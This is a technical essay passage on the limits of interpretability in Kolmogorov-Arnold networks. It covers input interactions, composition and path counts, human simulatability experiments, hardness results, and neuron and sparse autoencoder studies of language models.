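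*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) writes the product both as a difference of squares and, for positive inputs, as exp(ln x + ln y). The second version is the division network with the curve on y flipped, so it needs only one hidden node and three curves. Its plots look nothing like lines and parabolas, but the interaction at x = 3 and y = 2 is the same. The exponential's bend equals its output, 6, and the logarithms have slopes 1/3 and 1/2, so the interaction is 6 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1.

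*KAN 2.0* also gives a version that allows negative inputs. It adds a large constant c to both inputs before taking logarithms, and subtracts c(x + y) + c² at the end. For x = 3, y = 2 and c = 10, this gives 13 × 12 − 50 − 100 = 6. If the inputs only range from −1 to 1, the curve ln(x + 10) is almost a straight line, and a reader could easily mistake it for an additive effect.

The plots do contain everything needed for the formula, and combining three or six curves is manageable.

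### How many interactions there are

A function of n inputs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of inputs that might interact, which is 28 pairs for eight inputs and 8,128 for 128. In a KAN, every hidden node may contribute to the interaction between every pair. A KAN with 128 inputs, 128 hidden nodes and one output has 16,512 edge functions but up to 1,040,384 of these contributions, and each can change whenever an input changes.

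Interactions may also involve more than two inputs. In a three-way interaction, the strength of the interaction between x and y depends on z. The formula has the same form, but uses the third derivative of the outer curve and three slopes. A parabola's third derivative is zero, so a node with a parabolic outer curve can only produce pairwise interactions. An exponential has nonzero derivatives of every order, so it can produce interactions among all of its node's inputs. With 128 inputs there are 341,376 possible triples, and a second hidden layer would add more terms to each of these formulas.

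Many of the possible interactions may be negligible. Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Functional anatomy of Pythia-Herwig differences with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks*, found this with two programs that simulate particle collisions. The KANs had to tell from eight measurements which program had produced an event. Chattopadhyay used an [8, 1] network for the main analysis so that each measurement would have a single curve. A larger [8, 4, 1] network, with 36 curves, served to check how much the simpler one missed. The score was the probability of ranking a random event from one program above a random event from the other, so guessing would score 0.5. For the first stage of the simulation, the simpler network scored 0.9787 and the larger one 0.9924. For the two more complete versions of the simulation, both networks scored around 0.6 and differed by less than 0.001.

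Here eight curves did nearly as well as 36, and a reader can add up eight curves. Chattopadhyay warns that this doesn't prove the true relationship is additive. One also can't treat the difference between the two networks' outputs as the interaction, because the networks were trained separately and may divide up the additive part differently.

### Recovering interactions from the whole network

A computer can examine the function that the whole network computes, which avoids combining plots by hand. *KAN 2.0* calculates all the mixed derivatives and looks for groups of inputs that don't interact with each other. It repeats the test on the logarithm of the output to detect products, since log|xy| = log|x| + log|y| has no interaction. So whether two inputs interact can depend on the scale used to measure the output.

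This test doesn't use the individual curves, so it works on other networks too. In two examples in *KAN 2.0*, KANs and MLPs both reached the correct structure after enough training. The test is somewhat fragile because training fits a network's values and not its second derivatives. Adding 0.001 · sin(1000(x + y)) to a function changes its output by at most 0.001 but can change its mixed derivative by 1,000. *KAN 2.0* says such cases are unlikely in practice, but warns that the results can depend on the random seed and on the threshold for treating a derivative as zero.

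Functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) uses averages instead of derivatives. It splits a function into a constant, a main effect for each input, an interaction for each pair, and terms for larger groups:

f = f₀ + Σ_j f_j(x_j) + Σ_{j<k} f_jk(x_j, x_k) + …

The constant f₀ is the average output. The main effect f_j is the output averaged over all the other inputs with x_j held fixed, minus f₀. The pair term f_jk is the output averaged over the remaining inputs with both x_j and x_k held fixed, minus f₀ and the two main effects.

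In the earlier example of xy, if x and y are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 10, the average output is 25, the main effects are 5x − 25 and 5y − 25, and the interaction is (x − 5)(y − 5). For x = 3 and y = 2, the parts add up to 25 − 10 − 15 + 6 = 6. The main effects account for six-sevenths of the variance of the output. But if the inputs range from −5 to 5 instead, both main effects are zero everywhere, and the interaction accounts for all of the variance. The mixed derivative is 1 in both cases. The division into parts therefore depends on the distribution of inputs as well as the network, and someone who expects different inputs has to recalculate it.

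Friedman and Popescu used such averages to build a test for interactions. It measures how much of the joint effect of two inputs remains after subtracting their separate effects, and it requires only the model's outputs. They tried it on artificial data with 100 inputs, 92 of them irrelevant. The fitted model had 351 terms, and the test correctly identified a three-way interaction and a separate pairwise one. But they warn that when inputs are highly correlated, even a very accurate model can contain interactions absent from the process that produced the data.

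Averaging over many inputs takes a lot of computation for a black box, but the structure of a KAN helps. *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (Cheon, Joo and Lee, 2026) builds a model step by step from units of the form g(Σφ), each a single hidden node with its inner and outer curves. Each new unit corrects the remaining errors. To find the joint effect of two inputs, the method first adds the heights of their inner curves to get a total t. The other inner curves add a random amount s, whose distribution can be computed by combining one-dimensional distributions. Averaging g(t + s) over that distribution gives the joint effect without sampling, and the whole decomposition takes seconds to minutes. The calculation treats the inputs as independent, so when they are correlated it also averages over combinations that may never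 occur.

Cheon and colleagues compared their method with the explainable boosting machine, a readable model limited to main effects and interactions between pairs of inputs. Their method was significantly more accurate on 21 of 35 prediction tasks and less accurate on two. It used about twice as much computing time. A tuned black-box model made of decision trees still had the best average rank. On artificial functions, their method usually recovered how much of the variance came from each order of interaction, but it did badly on products of five or six inputs, where its typical errors were 56% and 82% of those from always guessing the average.

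For a typical task in this collection, main effects and pairwise interactions reproduced 99.2% of the variance of the model's predictions. In a model of house prices near Seattle, for example, a reader can see that enlarging a house from 1,500 to 4,000 square feet adds $300,000 at one latitude and $268,000 further south. The small remainder can still matter a great deal. When Cheon and colleagues removed all interactions among three or more inputs, the median increase in test error was only 4.1%, but on a task about video-game frame rates the error grew about twentyfold. On a task about the noise of aircraft wings, it rose from 1.10 to 3.41 decibels, compared with 1.55 for the explainable boosting machine. The curves and pair plots of the wing model therefore describe a much less accurate model than the one making the predictions. The method measures the size of the remainder but doesn't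 present it in a form a person can read.

### Multiplication nodes and functions of two inputs

Another approach is to change the network so that its diagram shows interactions. *KAN 2.0* adds multiplication nodes, which output the product of two sums rather than a single sum. A network with one such node learned xy using only straight-line component functions, and its diagram shows the multiplication. A KAN with two multiplication nodes also found the angular momentum of an oscillating particle, x·p_y − y·p_x, where p_x and p_y are the components of its momentum. *SINDy-KANs* (2026) adopts multiplication nodes on the grounds that they are easier to interpret than sums of squares, and *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) notes that they make networks for multiplicative functions more compact.

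How easily a reader can find interactions in a multiplication node depends on which curves enter it. If pruning leaves only a curve a(x) on one side and a curve b(y) on the other, the interaction between x and y is a′(x) · b′(y), which a reader can get from two plots. Before pruning, each side is a sum over all n inputs, so the node has 2n incoming curves. Every pair of inputs may interact in it, and each interaction depends on four slopes.

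Multiplication nodes also have practical drawbacks. In *LeanKAN*, Koenig, Kim and Deng (2025) criticise the multiplication layers of *KAN 2.0* for being bulky and of limited use as output layers. Replacing all the sums with products seems to work badly. In *Rethinking the Function of Neurons in KANs*, Altarabichi (2024) tried nine operations for the nodes, in all 81 combinations across two layers, on ten datasets. Multiplication in both layers had an average rank of 64.1, compared with 25.7 for addition and 19.1 for the mean. Some of these datasets have dozens or hundreds of inputs, and a product of that many numbers easily becomes tiny or enormous. *KAN 2.0* avoids this by multiplying only two sums at a time and keeping ordinary addition nodes alongside.

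A user who already knows about an interaction can also supply it as an input. The relativistic mass of a moving object is m₀/√(1 − v²/c²), and a KAN that receives m₀, v and c needs five edge functions to compute it. *KAN 2.0* reduced this to two by adding the factor 1/√(1 − v²/c²) as an extra input. This makes the plots much easier to read, but only because a physicist had already worked out how v and c combine.

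Pozdnyakov and Schwaller (2025), in *Lookup multivariate Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, replace the curves themselves with learned functions of two inputs, which one could draw as surfaces or heat maps. A layer with four inputs computes each of its outputs as

y = f₁(x₁, x₂) + f₂(x₃, x₄)

A single such function can represent x₁x₂ exactly, and its plot would show directly that the effect of x₁ depends on x₂. But Pozdnyakov and Schwaller designed these networks for efficiency and don't claim that they are easier to read. Each function has (G + 1)² adjustable values for a grid size of G, or 441 when G is 20. On a modern graphics processor, a layer runs about eight to ten times slower than an ordinary linear layer of the same shape, though a smaller network of these layers can reach the same accuracy.

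The order of the inputs also determines which ones are paired. In the layer above, x₁ and x₂ share a surface, but x₁ and x₃ do not. With 128 inputs, the first layer has surfaces for only 64 of the 8,128 pairs. All other interactions still have to arise in later layers, which apply nonlinear functions to sums of earlier functions' outputs.

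## What composition does to a reader's task

Most of the formulas so far describe networks with one hidden layer. Deeper networks compose many layers, and some researchers consider this an advantage of KANs. Barez and colleagues write that the design gives KANs an "explicitly compositional and thus more interpretable structure". A reader can follow such a network one step at a time, but with every added layer, more steps contribute to each output, and their combined effect can become much more complicated than any single curve.

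### Eight trillion paths

A plain KAN with six layers of edge functions and 384 nodes at every level, from the inputs to the outputs, has 6 × 384² = 884,736 edge functions. The model in *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* has the same number in its feed-forward layers, although it also has other components between them. In the plain KAN, a path from one input to one output passes through one of 384 nodes in each of the five hidden layers, so 384⁵, or about 8.3 trillion, paths connect them.

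Finding the effect of an input means multiplying the slopes along each path and adding the results, as in the KAN that multiplied 3 by 2. The sum had only two terms in that network, but here it has 8 trillion, some positive and some negative, and any of them can change when an input changes.

A computer can find the effect of one input on all 384 outputs without listing the paths. It works through the network layer by layer, keeping 384 running totals, which takes about 740,000 multiplications. But the result is one number per output, valid only for small changes around one particular set of inputs, and a reader can't tell from it which curves to look at. If a few paths carry almost the whole effect, a reader can study those, but no short list of curves will account for an effect that remains after billions of small contributions have partly cancelled. Drawing a KAN's curves doesn't reduce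 the number of paths, though an MLP of the same shape has just as many.

### Simple curves, complicated compositions

Even a single path can be hard to follow. The cubic 4x³ − 3x rises, falls and rises again for x between −1 and 1, so its plot is easy to describe. In a chain of six such curves, the reader sees six identical plots with two turning points each, but the composed function is a polynomial of degree 3⁶ = 729. It swings between −1 and 1 in 729 alternately rising and falling stretches. Near x = 0, changing x by about 0.004 is enough to take the output from one extreme to the other.

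Composing splines can also multiply the number of pieces. Schoots and colleagues prove that composing a piecewise linear function of k segments with one of k′ segments gives at most k × k′ segments, so composing six curves with three segments each can produce up to 729. The number can grow even faster with cubic pieces, because a single piece can cross the same breakpoint of the next curve up to three times.

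These are worst cases, because the number of segments multiplies only if the curves turn back, so that different stretches of the input map to the same part of the next curve. If every curve always rises or always falls, the breakpoints add up instead, and six curves with three segments each give at most 13 segments. So a path's complexity depends on the shapes of the curves that training produces.

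Schoots and colleagues also show how to translate a KAN with piecewise linear curves into a ReLU network, an MLP that uses ReLU as its fixed function. Suppose a curve has slopes a₁, a₂ and a₃, changes slope at b₁ and b₂, and starts on a line through the origin. Then

φ(x) = a₁x + (a₂ − a₁)·ReLU(x − b₁) + (a₃ − a₂)·ReLU(x − b₂)

Each ReLU term is zero until x passes its breakpoint, and then it changes the slope. For example, with slopes 1, −1 and 0 and breakpoints at 2 and 5, φ(6) = 6 − 2 × 4 + 1 × 1 = −1. Schoots and colleagues count one unit per segment, so a layer of 384² curves with three segments each becomes 442,368 units, and the six-layer network becomes 2,654,208. Cubic splines also need units that raise values to powers, so the result is no longer an ordinary ReLU network.

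Such networks divide the input space into regions, and within each region the output is a linear formula. Schoots and colleagues give an upper limit on the number of regions, which is the number of segments per curve raised to the power of the number of edge functions. A [2, 5, 1] KAN has fifteen edge functions, so with three segments per curve the limit is 3¹⁵, or about 14 million. This limit is very loose, because the first-layer breakpoints divide the plane into at most 11 × 11 = 121 rectangles, and the five outer curves can cut each rectangle into at most 51 regions, for a total of at most 6,171. That would still be many formulas for a network with fifteen simple curves.

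The opposite translation, from an MLP to a KAN, is more important because it shows that readable curves aren't sufficient for understanding. If the MLP is a ReLU network, the KAN has the same depth and width, and every edge function is a straight line or a line with one bend. But the conversion adds no information, so if nobody understands the original network, the KAN is just as hard to understand. This is a problem for Schoots and colleagues' suggestion that users could train a ReLU network and then convert it to gain the interpretability of a KAN. A trained KAN may still be easier to understand than an MLP, but only if training arranges its parts in a more helpful way.

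### Small errors in many summaries

A reader who describes a curve as "roughly a logarithm" replaces it with an approximation. Suppose the reader approximates each of the 384 curves entering a node with a typical error of 0.01. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the sum is typically off by 0.01 × √384, or about 0.2. If they all have the same sign, the sum is off by about 3.84. Errors could have the same sign if the reader approximated many curves that level off at the top by straight lines that keep rising.

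Whether an error of 0.2 matters depends on the size of the sum and on the curves that follow. A curve with a slope of 2 doubles a small error in its input, while a flat one removes it. Suppose the errors in the six-layer network are independent, and the slopes after the first layer have random signs and a typical size of 0.05. Errors from earlier layers then stay about the same size, each layer adds its own 0.2, and the final error is about 0.5. With a typical slope of 0.1, errors almost double from layer to layer and reach about 6.6 at the output. The summaries are equally accurate in both cases, so comparing each one with its plot can't show a reader how large the final error will be. The reader has to test them in the full network, as Sovrano and colleagues did with their candidate functions.

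### How much people can follow

Experiments suggest that people have trouble with far smaller models. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight properties of an apartment, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. The two-property model priced an apartment at $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. Both models gave the same rounded predictions for the ten ordinary apartments in the test, so only the presentation differed.

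In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what the model would predict before seeing its answer. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-property model came closest, while those who saw all eight coefficients did worst, even compared with people who saw none. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had planned the first comparison but noticed the poor performance with eight coefficients only afterwards.

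Seeing the coefficients also didn't help people notice mistakes. The model gave bathrooms so much weight that it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, participants who saw the coefficients corrected this prediction less than those who didn't. There was no such difference in the third experiment, where people gave their own estimate before they saw the model. The difference reappeared in the fourth, but almost none remained when a message pointed out the unusual layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect the model's details distracted people from the apartment.

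An eight-property linear model is equivalent to a KAN with eight straight edge functions and no hidden nodes, so the result is discouraging for anyone hoping that people will absorb hundreds of curves. But the participants were laypeople making quick estimates. The readable coefficients did help the researchers, who had time and knew what they were looking for. They saw how much weight the model gave bathrooms and chose the unusual apartments accordingly, which they note would have been harder with a black box.

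In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked people to work through entire models. They recruited 1,000 participants and analysed the answers of 930 who passed a simple arithmetic check and reported making a full effort. Each participant received a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a yes-or-no answer) and a tiny neural network, with step-by-step instructions for the arithmetic. For each model, participants calculated the answer for one input, then had to say what the answer would be if the input changed slightly, with their earlier calculations still in view.

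| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% on either question, and the 54% for the neural network after the change was not significantly better than that. These networks were only three nodes wide and had at most five inputs. Slack and colleagues had planned to include models with ten inputs but dropped them because pilot participants took so long. Even so, some people spent more than half an hour on a network.

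They also counted the operations that each calculation required, and suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100. The evidence for this number is weak because only the neural networks needed that many operations, so the difficulty may have come from the type of model. Decision trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose. They mention six earlier studies with 900 participants, in which more complex sets of rules slowed people down but didn't significantly reduce their accuracy.

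Neither experiment used KANs, and reading a height off a curve may be easier than multiplying decimals. The experiments measured simulatability, and a computer can do the calculations for the reader, so the results don't rule out people understanding large networks. They do show that displaying every part is not much help unless someone finds a shorter description, and that researchers should test whether people can use a display before calling it interpretable.

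### Questions that computers also find hard

Some questions about a model are difficult even for a computer that can read every curve perfectly. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies this difficulty in additive models, including spline-based ones, which are equivalent to KANs without hidden nodes. It mostly considers models that output yes when the sum of the curves exceeds a threshold.

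Suppose a bank approves a loan if the sum of three curves is above zero. The curve for debt never falls below −2, the curve for age never falls below −1, and an applicant's income contributes 4. Even in the worst case the total is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, so income alone guarantees approval. A person could check this from the plots, using only the lowest points of the debt and age curves. The highest and lowest points of the curves are also enough to find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a decision, or the fewest inputs that would have to change to reverse it. For splines, a computer can do all of this in time proportional to the size of the model.

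Counting is much harder. Suppose the income in this example contributed only 2, so that some combinations of debt and age led to rejection, and we wanted to know what share of all combinations leads to approval. With 40 further yes-or-no inputs, there would be 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, combinations. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding this share is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method exists. The difficulty arises because many combinations of heights may fall just above or just below the threshold, and it does not depend on composition or the shapes of the curves.

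The same applies to Shapley values, a popular way to divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs. If the model predicts a number, such as a price, each spline's share is easy to calculate because the contributions add up. If the model gives a yes-or-no answer, the threshold makes each input's effect depend on the other inputs, and the calculation becomes #P-complete.

A computer can get around this by adding the inputs one at a time and tallying how many combinations lead to each total, provided each input has only a few possible values and the heights are rounded to limited precision. Random sampling can also estimate the share of approvals.

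Composition makes the easy questions hard as well. Bassan and colleagues compare their results with what earlier work had proved about neural networks. For models with continuous inputs and yes-or-no answers, the comparison looks like this:

| Question | Sum of splines | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Do these inputs guarantee the decision? | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set that guarantees it? | Easy | Hard |
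| What is the fewest inputs one must change to reverse it? | Easy | Hard |
| Does this input ever affect the decision? | Easy | Hard |
| In what share of cases does the decision stay the same? | Hard | Hard |

"Easy" means that an efficient method exists, and "hard" means that none exists under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP. One can rewrite any ReLU network as a piecewise linear KAN of the same depth and width, so all of these questions are at least as hard for such KANs as for ReLU networks. The first question is particularly relevant to ruling out unwanted behaviour because it asks for a guarantee that covers every value of the remaining inputs. With one layer, a reader can get this guarantee from the lowest points of a few curves. With hidden layers, the lowest points of different curves may never occur together, so the reader has to work out which combinations are possible.

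These results concern the networks of each kind that are hardest to analyse. A particular trained KAN may be much easier, and programs that verify neural networks sometimes obtain guarantees. But no method for reading the curves can be efficient for all KANs unless those standard assumptions are wrong.

### A microprocessor with every part known

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) analysed the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers, as if it were a brain. The chip's parts are transistors, which are even simpler than edge functions. Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors, knew exactly how a transistor behaves, and could simulate the chip while it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then tested whether a range of standard neuroscience methods would reveal how the chip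 processes information.

In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while 186 others were each needed for only one game. Jonas and Kording knew that these 186 belonged to general-purpose circuits such as adders, which combine two numbers, so calling one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading. The experiment identified transistors that a game needed but did not show what they did.

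Jonas and Kording also plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Some transistors showed a strong, simple relationship even though they had no direct role in setting the brightness. Another method reduced the activity of the whole chip to six patterns. Some of these matched real signals, including the chip's clock, but that didn't explain how the chip carries out instructions. They concluded that their results fell well short of the understanding that electrical engineering students acquire.

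Jonas and Kording had complete knowledge of the chip's parts and wiring, like someone who has all the curves and connections of a KAN, and this didn't automatically lead them to understand the whole. But the analogy has limits. An edge function is an exact rule for part of the computation, so it corresponds to the known behaviour of a transistor and not to the misleading plots of activity against brightness. Jonas and Kording also deliberately used only the methods of neuroscience. An engineer with the same wiring diagram would have looked for adders, and they say that knowing about adders would have helped them search. They blame their methods and do not claim that the chip is beyond understanding.

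Unlike a KAN, which computes its output in one pass, the chip has memory and runs through many cycles. The curves in a KAN vary, so they might offer more clues than the chip's transistors, which are all of one type. But people designed the chip to have an orderly structure, which nobody does for a trained network.

### Whether training produces modules

The most common reply to worries about size is that people understand software and processors, despite their enormous numbers of simple parts, because the parts form modules with names and known functions. The 6502 supports this reply. Jonas and Kording describe how its transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders belong to an arithmetic unit. Someone who knows that this unit adds two numbers can follow an instruction without thinking about transistors.

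In *Interpreting “Interpretability” In ML and Physics*, a talk to physicists, Gambhir (2025) calls a three-layer image classifier only "somewhat interpretable" even with full access to the code, but considers the Standard Model of particle physics very interpretable although its calculations involve giant integrals. Physicists can use ideas such as virtual particles to estimate many results without doing the integrals. A long list of exact component functions doesn't supply concepts of this kind.

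Modules would greatly reduce the complexity of a KAN. Suppose everything that reached the output of the six-layer network had to pass through a single node in the third hidden layer. A reader could then study the two halves separately. There are 384² = 147,456 paths from an input to that node and as many from the node to an output, so the reader would have to consider about 295,000 paths instead of 8 trillion. If the value at the node also had a simple meaning, such as the distance between two points, the reader could understand the second half without remembering how the first half worked. The small KAN that Ziming Liu and colleagues trained on the distance formula had this kind of structure after pruning.

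It is less clear whether large networks develop modules on their own. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports some encouraging results from conventional neural networks trained on tasks with a modular structure. Adding certain kinds of noise during training, or a penalty with an equivalent effect, produced connections that matched this structure without explicit pruning. When training data were limited, the modular networks also performed far better than fully connected ones on unfamiliar kinds of input.

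But the paper describes modular solutions as a "vanishingly small" part of all solutions to such problems, and training for accuracy alone does little to favor them. The experiments also used conventional networks and problems whose modules the researchers knew in advance. They don't show that a wide KAN would form modules when trained on language, or that language divides into modules at all.

Separate modules would not be enough to make a trained network understandable. The designers of the 6502 processor named its adders and registers and decided what they should do before anyone laid out the transistors. With a trained network, someone has to find the boundaries between modules, work out what information crosses them, and check that the resulting description holds on new inputs. Even a group of hidden nodes that is separate from the rest of the network may compute something for which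 people have no concept.

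## What readable neurons did and did not explain in multilayer perceptrons

Researchers have already tried to find a concept for every neuron, or hidden node, in conventional MLPs. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) recount in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that researchers initially hoped individual neurons would be the right units for explaining a network. Image networks gave them some encouragement, because the pictures that activated a neuron most strongly often had something in common, such as a texture, a dog's head or a bicycle wheel. This hope closely resembles the one for KANs, and researchers have tested it for longer.

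### Removing neurons

If a neuron with a clear meaning does an important job, removing it should do more damage than removing a neuron without one. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on three networks that classify images. They measured how strongly each neuron favours one class of images:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

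Here μ_max is the neuron's average activity on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activity on all the others. A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and one that is active only on cats scores 1. Morcos and colleagues then held individual neurons at zero and measured how much the network's error rose.

In an MLP trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors across a whole image, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers. In the third and largest network, selective units were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective neurons might mislead researchers,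 but they measured selectivity only for whole classes, not for features such as wheels or fur.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that removing a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes while barely changing overall accuracy. In a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of places, removing a unit that was active on beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss on one class out of 365 changes the average by only 0.06 points. For more than half the units in the same layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. A unit's selectivity again predicted the overall damage poorly, but it predicted the largest loss on a single class well.

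Labelling a unit "bed" helped predict which classes would lose accuracy when it was removed, but the label didn't identify everything the network uses to recognise a bedroom. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five most important units for a class, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that removal experiments show how much a trained network relies on a selective unit, but not whether the network needed to develop such units. It also describes an experiment in which removing a selective unit hurt performance on particular classes, but not always on the class the unit favoured.

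### A neuron that seemed to change its meaning

Researchers usually label a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found a serious problem with this method when they applied it to BERT, an early language model: the label depended on which collection of text they used. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets. Anyone who had used only one collection would have had a convincing but incomplete label.

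To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some contained the top sentences for a random direction (a random weighted mixture of all the neurons in the layer), and others contained random sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators saw a pattern |
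|---|---|---|
| A single neuron | 25 | 80% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text. Random directions looked just as meaningful as the neurons, which is an even more serious problem for the method. A clear pattern in the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that neuron as a unit.

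Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences produce similar activity, so they form clusters, and each dataset occupies its own region. The most extreme sentences in any direction are therefore likely to come from one cluster and resemble each other, but a different dataset will have a different cluster at the extreme. Some directions did keep their meaning across datasets, and Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every label on several.

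### Testing written labels

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI automated the labelling by having GPT-4 write a short description of each of about 300,000 neurons in an older language model, GPT-2 XL. They scored each description by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activity. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, then examined 300 descriptions from the top-scoring 0.6%.

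The first test compared when the neurons were active with their descriptions. On average, a neuron was active for 64% of the test phrases that fitted its description, and only 50% of the phrases that activated it fitted the description. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

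Such labels can still get high scores because the scoring used only ten text samples per neuron, five containing the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but five random samples will almost never contain "2001", so the label will probably get a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used the neurons in the way their labels described. If certain neurons represent the year, copying their activity from a run on "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. They ran such tests for numbers, verbs, times and locations, choosing neurons by how well the labels scored. On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Only neurons chosen by labels about numbers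 did better than chance. Neurons chosen by their measured activity on the relevant words had much larger effects, but it took hundreds of them, and they found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough.

They also doubt that ordinary language is precise enough for this purpose. The label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron, for example. They would prefer explanations in a formal language, such as a programming language, that describe how groups of neurons work together. An edge function in a KAN is formal, but it describes only a single connection.

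### From neurons to features

Many researchers concluded that neurons were the wrong units because so many of them are polysemantic. They turned to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activity h as a sum of learned directions:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F d_F

Each direction d stands for a feature, z is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. There are usually far more features than neurons, but training keeps nearly all the z values at zero for any given input, so a reader needs to interpret only the few active features.

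In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied autoencoders with up to 34 million features to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and on pictures of it, and raising or lowering features often changed the model's behaviour in the way their labels suggested. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a time. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or parts of words). Templeton and colleagues say that their set of features is incomplete and that they have no rigorous way to check whether it captures the model's computations.

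Sparse autoencoder features do seem to be an improvement on neurons. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared the two in the language model Gemma 2 2B. They listed the 80 most active neurons for each of four parts of speech, and about 38% of these were common to all four lists. With features, the overlap was about 18%. When they partially suppressed the activity associated with a concept, using features was more selective than using neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they switched the relevant units off completely, features were better in only 19 of 40.

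### Different features from the same activity

If sparse autoencoders found the true parts of a model, training one twice should give the same parts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds. They matched the features across each pair and counted two as shared if their directions were close enough. Autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. Those with 32,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%, and even after nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical run had appeared in no other.

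The features that did not reappear in another run were less interpretable on average, but some had clear and accurate labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases. An older type of autoencoder gave more consistent results, so the amount of variation depends partly on the method.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on the activity of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. This is much higher than the figures from Paulo and Belrose, but the models differ, and this study used smaller dictionaries and a less strict rule for counting a match. Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing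 four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were often active on word fragments or punctuation.

The unstable features changed individually from run to run, but they were not just noise, because together they covered much the same region of the model's activity. The hidden nodes of a KAN can mix in a similar way, so the function their curves add up to may be reproducible even when the individual curves are not.

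### Features that are not the smallest parts

Leask and colleagues tested whether features are complete (no important ones are missing) and atomic (none can be broken down further). They compared autoencoders of different sizes on GPT-2. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in a smaller one. Adding such features to the smaller autoencoder generally improved its accuracy, which shows that it had missed information.

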